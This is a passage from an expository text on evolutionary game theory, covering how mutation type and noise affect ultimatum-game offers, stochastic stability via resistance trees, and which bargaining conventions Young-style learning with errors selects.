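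They replaced these global mutations with local ones. A mutant's offer and minimum are each the parent's value plus a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1. Values that would fall below 0 or above 1 are set to the boundary. Between 0.1 and 0.9, steps up and down are equally likely. A small bias remains near the edges, where, for example, a parent at 0 has mutant offspring that average 0.025.

In their version, offers and minimums also mutate separately, so the threat to reject low offers can disappear without changing anyone's payoff. In a population of Anns, a mutant who still offers 0.3 but would accept 0.2 earns exactly as much as everyone else and may spread by chance. Once it has spread, a member who cuts the offer to 0.2 earns 1.1, while the others earn about 1. Akdeniz and van Veelen found that separate mutation made a modest difference, and only when selection was strong and mutation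 rare. Most of the change in their results therefore came from making mutations local.

### Lower offers and a wider gap

Average offers and minimums were lower with local mutations than with global ones, and reaching human levels required weaker selection. When *w* was 1 or 10, the averages stayed below human levels even at a mutation rate of 1, where every newcomer is a mutant. With global mutations, a rate of 1 always brings both averages to 1/2, because newcomers then inherit nothing from their parents and payoffs have no effect.

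Rand and colleagues had run their own check with local mutations, drawing each mutant from a bell-shaped distribution that peaked at the parent's value. They described their results as robust. Average minimums stayed above zero, and average offers stayed above average minimums. This is compatible with the other finding, which concerns the size of these differences rather than whether they exist.

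Under strong selection, local mutations also produced a clear gap between the average offer and the average minimum, whereas global mutations produced hardly any. This is because a slightly higher offer is accepted by many more responders if their minimums are close together. Suppose that 70% of responders have a minimum of 0.1, the other 30% have mutated to other values, and a proposer considers raising the offer from 0.1 to 0.15.

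| Where the strays' minimums lie | Acceptance at 0.1 | Acceptance at 0.15 | Proposer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 73% | 74.5% | Falls from 0.657 to 0.633 |
| Evenly between 0 and 0.2 | 85% | 92.5% | Rises from 0.765 to 0.786 |

When mutations are local, proposers therefore gain by offering more than the usual minimum. As in the minigame, responders gain less from lowering their minimums as low offers become rarer, and minimums cannot fall below 0. New mutations keep the average offer and the average minimum above 0, with the average offer higher.

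People also offer more, on average, than the minimum they would accept. Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game: An agent-based model with interbirth intervals and population structure*, report an average offer of 0.415 and an average minimum of 0.271 from several meta-analyses. Local mutations also lead to average offers above average minimums, for a reason that has to do with the game, but under strong selection both averages are far below the human ones.

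Switching to local mutations removes most of the bias, but it also makes each mutation smaller, which leaves the population less varied. Some of the fall in offers may come from this loss of variety rather than from removing the bias. Separating the two effects would be difficult because an offer near 0 has no room for a large step down.

### Why weak selection can fit almost any average

Even with local mutations, a modeller can match human averages by weakening selection enough. Akdeniz and van Veelen give three reasons why such a fit is weak evidence.

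A match with experiments is practically guaranteed, because a modeller can get any average between 0 and 1/2 by choosing the selection strength *w*, and that range includes nearly everything observed. When *w* is 0, payoffs have no effect, and every change in the population is exactly as likely as its mirror image, in which an offer or minimum of 0.2 becomes 0.8. Over a long run, the average offer and the average minimum must therefore both be 1/2. Very strong selection brings them close to 0. The upper limit of 1/2 comes only from the range of strategies that the model allows. If offers and minimums could only run from 0 to 0.6, weak selection would bring both averages to 0.3.

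A second problem is that the simulated averages cover millions of generations, whereas an experiment measures one population at one time. With *w* and *u* both at 0.001, nearly all members of the simulated population have the same strategy at any moment, but that strategy wanders over the whole range from 0 to 1. If different human societies correspond to different moments in the simulation, people within a society should be almost identical and societies should differ enormously. Experiments find far more variation within populations and far less between them. Changing the type or rate of mutation does not solve the problem:

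| Mutations under weak selection | Variation within the population | Population average over time |
|---|---|---|
| Global and rare | Almost none | Jumps across the whole range |
| Global and frequent | Strategies spread almost evenly from 0 to 1 | Stays near 1/2 |
| Local and rare | Almost none | Wanders slowly across the whole range |
| Local and frequent | Some | Wanders across the whole range |

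Akdeniz and van Veelen measured how much the population average wandered by calculating its variance over time. Picking a new average at random from 0 to 1 in every period would give a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. With rare local mutations, the variance was slightly higher than this, because the population tends to linger at 0 and at 1. Such a model predicts almost nothing about what an experimenter will find.

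The third mismatch is that offers and minimums move almost independently under very weak selection. The average offer is therefore below the average minimum nearly half the time, and when this happens in a population with little variation, almost every game ends in rejection. In cross-cultural experiments, by contrast, offers are related to the offer that would earn proposers the most in each society.

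Schank and Miller also object to the weak-selection account on biological grounds. Dividing resources was essential to human survival, they argue, so it is hard to see why selection on it would have been weak or mutation so frequent. In their own simulations, generous offers and a wide gap evolved when agents lived in groups and had to wait a minimum time between births. When agents lived in a single large mixed population, the waiting time made almost no difference.

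### The same correction in an infinite population

The uniform errors in the model of Gale and colleagues are global mutations too. Akdeniz and van Veelen reworked that model with local mutations, which in their equations move a strategy by at most two of fifty steps, and gave proposers and responders the same mutation rate. Local mutations needed a much higher rate, 0.75 in their example, to produce the average offers and minimums that global mutations produced at 0.15. At that higher rate, errors have three times the weight of learning, which is hard to believe of experienced players.

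The comparison at equal mutation rates shows that global errors account for much of the generosity at high noise. But it does not test the case in which responders err more often than proposers. The results of Gale and colleagues that held up best came from that case, with much lower mutation rates.

Akdeniz and van Veelen also found that the same mutation rate can lead to more than one stable outcome. With global mutations at a rate of 0.05 and a pie of 50 units, most proposers can end up offering 7.5, 8.5 or 9.5, depending on where the population starts. At rates of 0.075 and above, they found only one outcome, whatever the starting point. They suggest that Gale and colleagues missed the multiple outcomes for lack of computing power. This is only partly fair, because Gale and colleagues had reported that the final offer varied with the starting point when noise depended on the stakes. But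 they computed their table of offers for fixed noise rates from a single starting point, so each entry may be only one of several possible outcomes.

In the ultralong run, the average offer in a finite population depends on how much time play spends near each of these outcomes, and no longer on where play started.

### What the cost of mistakes still explains

Proposers still lose more from a mistake than responders do after the bias is corrected, so they still do better by offering more than most responders demand. With local mutations, this asymmetry is the main reason offers stay above zero, but it raises them much less than the bias did.

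Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt that noise could be the main source of human fairness, partly because people also depart from selfishness in games where noise cannot help explain why. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate, both have the same options and payoffs, so neither loses more from a mistake than the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to hand over money and the other whether to return some of it. These roles differ, but the selfish outcome, in which nobody hands over or returns any money, is very stable even with noise.

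## Which equilibrium remains when mistakes become very rare?

In 1990, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed a way to calculate what share of its time a population spends at each stable outcome in the very long run, as mistakes become rarer. In 1993, Young developed the method further, as did Kandori, Mailath and Rob in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*. When mistakes are very rare, the population often spends nearly all its time at one outcome, even in games with several stable outcomes.

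### Counting mistakes

*Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) illustrates the method with a game in which two players each choose strategy 1 or strategy 2. Each earns 8 if both choose 1, and 6 if both choose 2. If their choices differ, the player who chose 2 gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Suppose 100 people all play one another in every period, and each chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous period. Strategy 2 is the better choice when more than 40% of the others play it. The population therefore settles permanently on everyone playing 1 or everyone playing 2, depending on where it starts.

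A process of this kind is a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of moving to any state depends only on the current state. Here the state is the number of people playing 2. Suppose that in every period each person has a small probability ε of doing the opposite of the best reply. Every state can then lead to every other, so the chain has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives the share of time it spends in each state over a very long period, wherever it began. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not vanish as ε goes to zero.

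If everyone plays 1, the population moves to strategy 2 only when at least 40 people err in the same period, which has a probability of order ε⁴⁰. The opposite move takes 61 simultaneous mistakes, with a probability of order ε⁶¹. As ε falls, the second probability shrinks much faster than the first. When mistakes are very rare, the population therefore spends almost all its time with everyone playing 2, although everyone would earn more if they all played 1.

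Mailath and colleagues proved that in symmetric games with two strategies and two equilibria of this type, mistakes select the risk-dominant equilibrium, whose strategy earns more on average against an opponent who is equally likely to play either one. Here that is strategy 2, which earns 5 on average against such an opponent, while strategy 1 earns 4.

### Finding the cheapest tree

The exponents 40 and 61 are resistances. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) defines a move as having resistance *R* if its probability always lies between two constant multiples of ε to the power *R*. If people err independently at the rate ε, the resistance is the number of mistakes the move requires. A move that ordinary learning can make without mistakes has resistance 0.

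When there are more than two resting states, the easiest route between two of them may pass through a third, so we compare trees of moves instead of only direct moves. A tree has one state as its root and one arrow out of every other state, so that following the arrows from any state leads to the root. Its total resistance is the sum of the resistances along its arrows. For each state, we find the lowest total resistance of any tree rooted there. The stochastically stable states are those for which this minimum is smallest.

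Every tree includes an arrow out of every state except its root, so a state that is hard to leave adds a large resistance to every tree not rooted there.

### Thirty responders who best-reply

The ultimatum minigame is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose there are 30 proposers and 30 responders. In each period, every player has some chance of reconsidering. A player who reconsiders switches to the other strategy if it would earn more against the other side's current play, and stays put if the two strategies tie. Each player also switches by mistake with probability ε.

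High offers are worth making when at most 20 of the 30 responders would accept a low one. Without mistakes, the population can therefore stay in any of 21 states where all offers are high and 0 to 20 responders would accept a low one. It can also stay at the subgame-perfect equilibrium, where all offers are low and everyone accepts them.

While all offers are high, each mistake can raise or lower the number of accepters by one, and the population can stay at the new number until the next mistake. Eventually, the number reaches 21. Low offers then earn 2.1 on average, so proposers switch to them, and the remaining rejecters start accepting. No step in this process requires more than one mistake.

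A single mistake by a proposer can remove the threat of rejection faster. One low offer among thirty gives every rejecter a reason to accept, and the threat disappears if enough of them reconsider before the proposer corrects the mistake.

Restoring the threat is much harder. At the subgame-perfect equilibrium, a responder who rejects by mistake loses 1 in every game and returns to accepting when she next reconsiders, so isolated mistakes do not accumulate. Proposers earn the same from either offer when ten responders reject, and they switch to high offers only when at least eleven reject at once, so the resistance is 11.

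There are 22 resting states, so each tree has 21 arrows. In the tree for the subgame-perfect equilibrium that requires the fewest mistakes, every arrow leads out of a high-offer state and requires one mistake, for a total of 21. For any high-offer state, the tree with the fewest mistakes has 20 arrows that require one mistake each and one that requires 11, for a total of 31. As ε falls, the share of time with high offers shrinks roughly in proportion to ε¹⁰, so only the subgame-perfect equilibrium is stochastically stable.

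Even when mistakes are fairly common, a mistake by at least one proposer is far more likely than simultaneous mistakes by eleven or more responders. If ε is 0.01, at least one of the thirty proposers errs in about one period in four. The chance that eleven or more responders err in the same period is about one in 200 trillion.

*Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction* (Hart, 1999) reaches the same conclusion for a two-player game with the same structure. In both games, rare mistakes lead to the equilibrium that Selten's trembling-hand test selects.

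### Credible threats can drift away too

Nöldeke and Samuelson (1993), in *An evolutionary analysis of backward and forward induction*, showed that this result does not hold in every game where players move in turn. In one of their examples, player 1 either stops the game or hands the move to player 2, who either stops it or hands the move to player 3, who chooses left or right.

| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
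|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 stops | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 3 chooses left | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Player 3 chooses right | −1 | −1 | 5 |

Player 3 would choose right, so player 2 does better by stopping, and player 1 does better by letting her. Everyone gets 1 in the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

This outcome also depends on a threat that player 3 doesn't carry out, because player 2 stops only to avoid what player 3 would do next. Unlike the responder's threat in the ultimatum game, this one is credible, since player 3 would gain by carrying it out. But player 3 doesn't get to move while player 2 stops, so the threat can drift just as an empty one can.

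In Nöldeke and Samuelson's model, a separate population of fixed size plays each role. Every member has an action and a set of beliefs about what the others do. In each period, a member learns with probability σ. She updates her beliefs about moves that people made, keeps her old beliefs about moves that nobody had a chance to make, and chooses a best reply. After that, she mutates with probability ε to an arbitrary action and arbitrary beliefs.

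*Stochastic evolutionary stability in extensive form games of perfect information* (Kuzmics, 2004) describes how this population can leave the subgame-perfect equilibrium. While player 2s stop the game, player 3s never move, and mutations can gradually lead all player 3s to plan on choosing left. The other players still believe that player 3s would choose right. Then one player 2 hands over the move by mistake and earns 5. If all the player 2s learn from this before any player 3 reconsiders, they all start to hand over the move. Player 1s now lose 1 whenever they let the game continue, and once they learn this, they all stop it at the start. Everyone then gets 0, and player 2s and player 3s can no longer learn from experience.

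If each population has *m* members, the learning that follows the mistake happens in exactly this order with probability σ²ᵐ(1 − σ)ᵐ. With ten members in each population and σ equal to 1/2, that is about one in a billion, but this probability does not depend on the mistake rate. As ε goes to zero with the population sizes fixed, only the number of mistakes required affects the result, and one mistake at a time is always enough. This is also true of the return, because player 2s can drift towards stopping while the game does not reach them. One player 1 who then lets the game continue by mistake will earn 1, and the others will follow. Both outcomes therefore keep a positive share of the time, however rare mistakes become.

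In a discussion paper, *The Evolutionary Foundations of Backward and Forward Induction*, Nöldeke and Samuelson described the general pattern for a class of games in which players move in turn. The limit always includes the subgame-perfect outcome, and it includes other outcomes too if the subgame-perfect one fails a strong test of local stability. The minigame avoids this problem because every player moves at its subgame-perfect equilibrium, so any drift from that equilibrium would cost someone money.

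The result also depends on how many players can change strategy at once. In Hart's model, at most one member of each population changes in a period. Once fewer than two-thirds of player 3s plan to choose right, player 2s begin to hand over the move, which gives player 3s a reason to choose right again. Player 3s switch back before many player 1s have reacted, so the subgame-perfect outcome holds.

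Hart found another game where even this slower process can fail. Player 1 can take 4 and end the game, or let player 2 move. Player 2 can end it with 5 for player 1 and 9 for herself, or let player 3 move. If player 3 moves, player 1 gets nothing, and player 2 gets 10 if player 3 chooses what is better for himself and nothing otherwise. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 1 takes the 4 because he expects player 2 to let player 3 move. Players 2 and 3 therefore never move, so both their populations drift.

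If more than four-fifths of player 2s come to favour ending the game, player 1s do better by letting them move. Player 2s then do best by ending the game unless at least nine-tenths of player 3s plan to make the better choice. Random drift may well leave fewer than nine-tenths planning it, and the remaining player 2s then learn to end the game too. The population can spend a positive share of its time in this other equilibrium, however low the mistake rate.

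### Larger populations bring subgame perfection back

Both counterexamples depend on populations of fixed size. Hart proved that the subgame-perfect equilibrium is the only outcome that remains if the populations grow as mistakes become rarer. In each period of his model, one randomly chosen member of each population may switch to a strictly better action, with probability σ, or mutate, with probability ε. He let ε go to zero and the size *m* of the smallest population go to infinity, while ε*m* stayed above some fixed positive number. The share of time in which at least 99% (or any other percentage below 100) of every population plan their subgame-perfect action then goes to 1. This holds even for populations that almost never get to move.

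The condition on ε*m* means that the expected number of mutations per generation, the time in which each member has on average one chance to change, does not fall towards zero. Larger populations help because a single mistake lasts longer in them. Suppose each population in Nöldeke and Samuelson's game has 1,000 members, σ is 1/2 and ε is 1 in 10,000. About once in 20,000 periods, a player 2 starts handing over the move by mistake. Only one member of each population can change per period, so he takes about 2,000 periods on average to correct himself. Player 3s then have something to learn from about a tenth of the time, but a mutation occurs among them only once in 10,000 periods, so learning corrects their drift long before it can go far.

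Some moves come up only if players at two or more earlier points make mistakes. When two mistakes are needed, the wait for such a move in a large population is on the order of 1/ε, rather than the 1/ε² it would be if both had to happen in the same period. The wait is shorter because a member who changes a plan that nobody tests loses nothing by it, so the change usually lasts until the other mistake occurs.

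Hart's theorem covers the case where the populations go to infinity before the mistake rate goes to zero, but not the opposite order. Gorodeisky (2006), in *Evolutionary Stability for Large Populations and Backward Induction*, later proved that the condition on ε*m* is unnecessary.

Kuzmics obtained a similar result for Nöldeke and Samuelson's model, with one population for each point at which someone moves. He kept σ fixed and let ε go to zero while ε*m* went to infinity for every population. Everyone can change in every period, so ε*m* is the expected number of mutations in a single period, and Kuzmics's condition is stronger than Hart's. When it holds, each possible move is made by someone in almost every period, so every plan is soon tested and people who learn have correct beliefs about what others would do.

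The probability of the lucky order of learning that undermined the equilibrium also falls, from one in a billion with ten members in each population to about one in 10⁹⁰ with 100. A transition is more likely than this because it needs only a large enough fraction of each population to learn in the right order, but its probability also goes to zero as the populations grow.

In another theorem, Kuzmics assumes that ε*m* stays above a fixed positive number, rather than that it goes to infinity. He also assumes that σ goes to zero more slowly than ε (ε/σ → 0). He published only a sketch of the proof and left open whether Hart's weaker conditions would be enough in Nöldeke and Samuelson's model.

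### Why do the noisy replicator equations disagree?

The model of Gale and colleagues also has very large populations and a constant supply of low offers, but the threat to reject those offers can persist if responders are more than 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. When Hart's model is applied to the minigame, the threat disappears. The noise ratio does not explain this difference, because Hart's theorem holds even if one population errs ten or a thousand times as often as another, provided that both error rates fall towards zero at the same speed.

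The models differ in how people respond to very small losses. In the replicator equations, as errors and low offers become rarer, learning weakens too. In Hart's model, a responder who loses a millionth of a unit per game by keeping her threat gives it up as readily as one who loses a whole unit. Even as errors become rarer, learning keeps its full strength whenever anyone makes a low offer.

| Model | Limit | Does learning weaken when little is at stake? | Outcome |
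|---|---|---|---|
| Nöldeke and Samuelson | ε → 0, with *m* fixed | No | Subgame-perfect outcome, sometimes others too |
| Hart | ε → 0 and *m* → ∞, with ε*m* ≥ δ > 0 | No | Subgame-perfect equilibrium |
| Kuzmics, σ fixed | ε → 0 and ε*m* → ∞ | No | Subgame-perfect equilibrium |
| Kuzmics, σ falling | σ → 0 and ε/σ → 0, with ε*m* ≥ δ > 0 | No | Subgame-perfect equilibrium |
| Gale and colleagues, minigame | Infinite populations; both noise rates → 0 in a fixed ratio | Yes | High offers can last if the ratio is above 5.8 |

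The replicator equations can describe people who copy one another, but copying does not explain why the threat survives. Hart showed that his result still holds if people adopt a better action more slowly when fewer others are using it. He acknowledged that if learning depends on the size of payoff differences, it might weaken in large populations, where one person's mistake barely changes everyone else's average payoff. He argued that even a slightly better action prevails given enough time.

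The time a population needs to reach the selected equilibrium varies enormously. In Bergin and Lipman's game with 100 people and a mistake rate of 1 in 100, the population would take about 10⁵² periods to move from strategy 1 to strategy 2, which is too long for the prediction to be useful for any real group. In the minigame with thirty best-repliers, by contrast, a single mistake can eliminate the threat, and mistakes happen every few periods.

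Gradual learners fall between these cases. At Gale and colleagues' attractor, they lose the threat only if many responders happen to drift the same way, which becomes less likely as the population grows, as in van Schoor's simulations. A larger population therefore protects the threat from chance in models where people respond to a loss in proportion to its size, but exposes it to more tests in models where they respond fully to any loss, however small. A proportional response seems closer to how people learn when a threat lowers a responder's payoff by about a thousandth of a unit per game.

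### When mistake rates depend on the situation

So far, we have counted mistakes on the assumption that people err equally often in every state. Bergin and Lipman questioned this. Economists usually interpret mistakes as experiments, and people who are already doing well have less reason to experiment. In Bergin and Lipman's game, everyone earns 8, the highest possible payoff, when everyone plays 1. When everyone plays 2, they earn 6 and might experiment in the hope of earning more.

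Suppose that people err at the rate ε when the population is heading for strategy 2, and at the lower rate εᵃ when it is heading for strategy 1, where *a* is greater than 1. With 100 players, the resistance to leaving strategy 1 rises from 40 to 40*a*, while the resistance to leaving strategy 2 stays at 61. If *a* is above 61/40, or about 1.53, the population spends nearly all its time at strategy 1, which reverses the earlier prediction. In very large populations, the threshold is 1.5. It is not absurd to assume that *a* is 2, which means that if people err once in 100 times when the population is heading for strategy 2, they err once in 10,000 times when it is heading for strategy 1.

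The prediction changes only if the two error rates fall towards zero at different speeds. If people at strategy 1 always erred exactly a hundred times less often than people at strategy 2, the resistances would still be 40 and 61, and the original prediction would hold.

Bergin and Lipman proved a much more general result. A process without mistakes may have many possible long-run distributions, including one for each of its resting states. Adding mistakes at rates that are arbitrarily small but vary between states can bring the process's long-run distribution arbitrarily close to any of these distributions. Rare mistakes therefore select an equilibrium only if something limits how much the mistake rate can vary between states.

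So suitable mistake rates could in principle also preserve the threat in the minigame, but with thirty responders the rates would have to differ enormously. Suppose players err at the rate ε at the subgame-perfect equilibrium and εᵃ when all offers are high. The minimum tree resistance is then 21*a* for the subgame-perfect equilibrium and 20*a* + 11 for a high-offer state, so high offers are selected only if *a* is above 11. If people made a mistake in one game out of ten at the subgame-perfect equilibrium, they would have to make fewer than one in 100 billion when offers were high.

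The direction of the difference is also uncertain. A responder who receives low offers earns 1 instead of 2, so dissatisfaction might lead her to experiment with rejecting them. But each rejection lowers her payoff by 1, whereas changing her plan while all offers are high doesn't affect her payoff. If people avoid mistakes that lower their payoffs, responders will err less often at the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which makes it even harder to leave. Among gradual learners, the same tendency helped preserve the threat, because it made responders noisier than proposers when offers were high.

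The same two ideas conflict in Bergin and Lipman's game. People earn less when everyone plays 2, so they have more reason to experiment, but a mistake there lowers their payoff by 6, compared with 4 when everyone plays 1. In *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, van Damme and Weibull (2002) model players who weigh the payoff losses from mistakes against the effort of avoiding them. These players err less often in the risk-dominant equilibrium, which favours the original prediction. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this result arises because players focus on payoff losses when they choose how often to err, not because avoiding mistakes takes effort.

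## Which division does noise favour when both sides make demands?

In the ultimatum game, one side makes an offer and only the other side can refuse. Many real bargains have no such order. A landlord and a tenant dividing a crop, for example, may each make a demand. The simplest model of this is the Nash demand game, in which both players name a share at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than the pie, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, they get nothing.

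Suppose the crop is ten units and demands are whole numbers from 1 to 9. If landlords demand 7 and tenants demand 3, a tenant who asks for 4 gets nothing, and one who asks for 2 gets one unit less. A landlord who changes his demand also loses, and the same holds for all nine ways to divide the crop exactly. Each division is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who deviates alone ends up worse off.

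When both sides make demands, a landlord who stops insisting on 7 has to demand less, which immediately lowers his payoff. This rules out the drift that weakens threats in the ultimatum minigame, where a responder can give up her threat without lowering her payoff. Noise can change the division only if one side makes enough mistakes to change the other side's best reply.

### Learning from past deals

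Peyton Young worked out how this happens in *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993). Agastya (1994), in *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes*, describes the process, in which one landlord and one tenant meet at random in each period. Each draws a random sample of the other side's demands from recent deals, assumes that the next opponent will behave like the sample, and makes the demand with the highest expected payoff. With a small probability, a player errs and demands something else.

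If nobody errs, play settles into a convention in which landlords always make the same demand and tenants always demand the rest. According to Agastya, it is enough for each player to sample fewer than half of the deals within memory. Gallo (2011), in *Bargaining and social structure*, explains that incomplete information keeps the two sides from reacting to each other in an endless cycle.

Any division can become a convention, so the long-run outcome depends on how many mistakes it takes to upset each one. Suppose the convention is (7, 3) and a share *p* of the tenants' demands in a landlord's sample are 4 instead of 3. The landlord expects 7(1 − *p*) if he keeps demanding 7 and gets 6 for certain if he demands 6, so he concedes a unit once *p* exceeds 1/7. A tenant at the same convention concedes only when more than 1/3 of the sampled landlords have asked for 8, because one unit is a larger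 share of 3 than of 7. At (5, 5), the threshold is 1/5 for both sides.

| Division | Larger share concedes above | Smaller share concedes above | Mistakes needed in a sample of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 1/9 | Never | 4 |
| 8, 2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 5 |
| 7, 3 | 1/7 | 1/3 | 5 |
| 6, 4 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 6 |
| 5, 5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 7 |

The last column includes ties, since an indifferent player may choose either demand. If one demand in twenty is a unit too high, about one sample in 34 contains at least five of these mistakes, but only about one in 660 contains at least seven.

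Mistakes in the other direction matter less, because when a tenant asks for too little, the landlord still gets what he demanded and misses only the chance of more. A landlord would switch from demanding 5 only if more than 5/9 of the tenants he sampled demanded just 1.

Mistakes lead to a lasting change only if several landlords in a row then happen to sample the same high demands and ask for 6. Tenants who sample those landlords find that they can safely demand 4, and once the old records have dropped out of memory, (6, 4) is the new convention. At every unequal division, the change that requires the fewest mistakes is a step towards equality, so each arrow in the tree that leads to (5, 5) requires as few mistakes as possible. As mistakes become rarer, the equal split is in place nearly all of the time.

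The result depends on samples being large compared with the number of possible divisions. If the players split the same crop into 100 smaller units, a landlord at (70, 30) concedes one unit when more than 1/70 of the demands in his sample are too high, and a landlord at (50, 50) does so when more than 1/50 are. In a sample of 35, a single mistake is enough in both cases, so the number of mistakes needed no longer singles out the equal split.

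### Who gives way first?

The equal split wins here because both sides have the same linear payoffs and equally large samples. In general, let *u*(*x*) be the landlords' payoff from a share *x* and *v*(1 − *x*) the tenants' payoff from the rest, and let δ be the smallest unit. Landlords concede when the share of high demands in their sample exceeds

(u(x) − u(x − δ)) / u(x)

In the convention that is hardest to upset, both sides would lose the same proportion of their payoff by conceding one unit, as nearly as whole units allow. As the unit δ shrinks, this division approaches the one that maximises the product *u*(*x*)·*v*(1 − *x*), which is the Nash bargaining solution. Nash derived it in 1950 from properties that he thought a reasonable agreement should have. Young's players don't consider these properties or know the other side's payoffs.

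The Nash solution favours the side that is more willing to take risks. If tenants' payoff is the square root of their share, they care more about avoiding a failed deal than about gaining an extra unit, so they concede sooner and end up with a third of the crop.

Information has a similar effect. A side with larger samples is harder to move, because the number of mistakes needed is the threshold multiplied by the sample size. Suppose landlords sample 40 deals and tenants sample 20. At (5, 5), four high demands can make a tenant concede, while a landlord needs eight. At (7, 3), a tenant needs seven and a landlord needs six. At every other whole-number division, five or fewer are enough to make one side concede. With finer units, the landlords' share approaches 2/3, which matches their share of the combined sample size (40 of 60).

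In Gallo's version, people learn about past deals from their contacts, and each group's bargaining power depends on its least-connected members. These members see the fewest deals, so it takes the fewest mistakes to change their demands, which weakens their whole group. Gallo applied this to the Fulton fish market in New York, where Asian buyers paid significantly less than white buyers for the same fish from white sellers. The price gap appeared only after a few hours of trading, as expected if the buyers were sharing information. But the explanation remains tentative because it assumes that the Asian buyers' networks were denser, which Gallo inferred partly from sociological studies of immigrant communities.

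Patience can also shift the division. Robles (2003), in *Evolution, Bargaining, and Time Preferences*, found that each side's discount factor, which measures how much it values later payoffs, acts as a weight in the Nash product. Making players more sophisticated changes the division less. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, added players who anticipate the other side's best reply and respond to it. The Nash solution still holds if everyone is equally well informed.

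Agastya changed how the surplus is divided when the two demands total less than the crop. Suppose landlords collect half of any surplus and tenants collect none. Landlords then lose less by conceding, because a landlord who demands 6 while tenants still demand 3 gets 6.5. At (7, 3), his threshold falls from 1/7 to 1/13, and in the long run landlords get about a third of the crop instead of half. If they collected the entire surplus, they would lose nothing by demanding less, and a single high demand in the sample would be enough to make them concede. Demanding 7 would then be weakly dominated, like the responder's threat in the ultimatum minigame.

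### When the two demands must match

Some agreements fail whenever the parties have different terms in mind, even if neither is asking for too much. Young and Burke's (2000) study of farming in Illinois, *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, describes customary contracts, whose standard terms last because people come to expect them and regard them as fair. In the contract game, each side names a contract, and both get nothing unless they name the same one. So a landlord who demands 7 now gets nothing if the tenant asks for only 2.

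Young (1998), in *Conventional Contracts*, found that learning with random errors tends to select efficient contracts whose payoffs lie near the middle of what is possible. These contracts approximate the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of their best possible payoff. Binmore, Samuelson and Young (2003), in *Equilibrium selection in bargaining models*, compared random and continuous best-response learning and derived a different sufficient condition for stochastic stability under each. According to Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, the 2003 paper also confirmed that random errors select the Nash solution in the demand game but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in the contract game.

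Naidu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three contracts. If we call the two sides tenants and landlords, the first contract pays tenants 5 and landlords 60, the second pays them 12 and 20, and the third pays them 36 and 1. The second is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because each side gets the same share of its maximum, one third. The first is the Nash solution because the product of its payoffs, 5 × 60, is the largest.

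Suppose there are 100 people on each side and everyone is using the first contract. If 13 landlords name the third contract by mistake, a tenant who sticks to the first earns 4.35 on average, while one who names the third earns 4.68, so tenants start to switch. It takes 25 mistakes to dislodge the middle contract and only 2 to dislodge the third, so the middle contract is the most stable.

### Errors in one's own favour

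The landlords in this example upset the first contract by asking for 1 instead of 60. Naidu and colleagues doubt that people in economic conflicts make many errors of this kind. Landlords or tenants who reject the usual terms normally want better ones, as employers do when they lock out workers whose demands they find excessive. Naidu and colleagues therefore assume that errors are intentional, meaning that people who depart from their best reply name only contracts that would pay them more if the other side agreed.

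| Tenants' and landlords' payoffs | Mistakes needed, any error possible | Mistakes needed, intentional errors only |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 60 | 13 | 75 |
| 12, 20 | 25 | 71 |
| 36, 1 | 2 | 75 |

With intentional errors, the second contract becomes the easiest to leave. The first and third tie in the table, so the comparison has to use the whole tree of moves leading to each contract. Moving from the third contract to the second and then to the first takes 146 mistakes in total. The trees leading to the second and third contracts take at least 150 and 170. The first contract, which is the Nash solution, is therefore stochastically stable.

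Allowing only intentional errors also reverses which side brings about a change. When any error is possible, the easiest way to upset a contract is through mistakes by the people who will lose from the change, because the other side readily accepts a better deal. When errors are intentional, the people who err stand to gain, but they must get the other side to accept a worse deal. The restriction doesn't change the outcome in the demand game, because high demands were already the easiest way to upset a convention.

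Intentional errors describe the motives in a conflict better, but they make change extremely slow in the contract game. When neighbouring contracts differ only slightly, about half of one population must err at almost the same time before the other side gives in. Tenants could do this by organising a strike, but the people in this model err independently. Some coordination need not change the outcome, since Newton (2012) found that the Nash solution also emerges when pairs of people sometimes decide together.

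Smaller groups have an advantage in this setting because half of their members are more likely to err together by chance. If each person errs one time in ten, at least five people in a group of 10 will err at once in about one period out of 600. In a group of 100, at least 50 will do so in about one period out of 10²³. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) used this effect to explain how unequal customs could persist. If errors are intentional enough and the subordinate class is large enough relative to the elite, the stochastically stable convention can be unequal and inefficient.

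### Errors that depend on their cost

The analysis so far assumes that every possible error is equally likely. Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, replaced this assumption with the logit rule, under which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(payoff/η), where η is the level of noise. Errors that lose more payoff are then rarer, and as η goes to zero, the resistance of a move is the total payoff people lose through the necessary errors, rather than the number of errors.

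In the contract game, a person who errs while everyone else follows the convention loses their entire payoff, so poorer people lose less and err more often. When errors are also intentional and contracts differ only slightly, about half of either side must err to overturn the convention, so the number of errors needed matters less than how much a person loses by erring. The most durable convention therefore gives the poorer side the highest possible payoff. This is the egalitarian solution, in which both sides earn the same.

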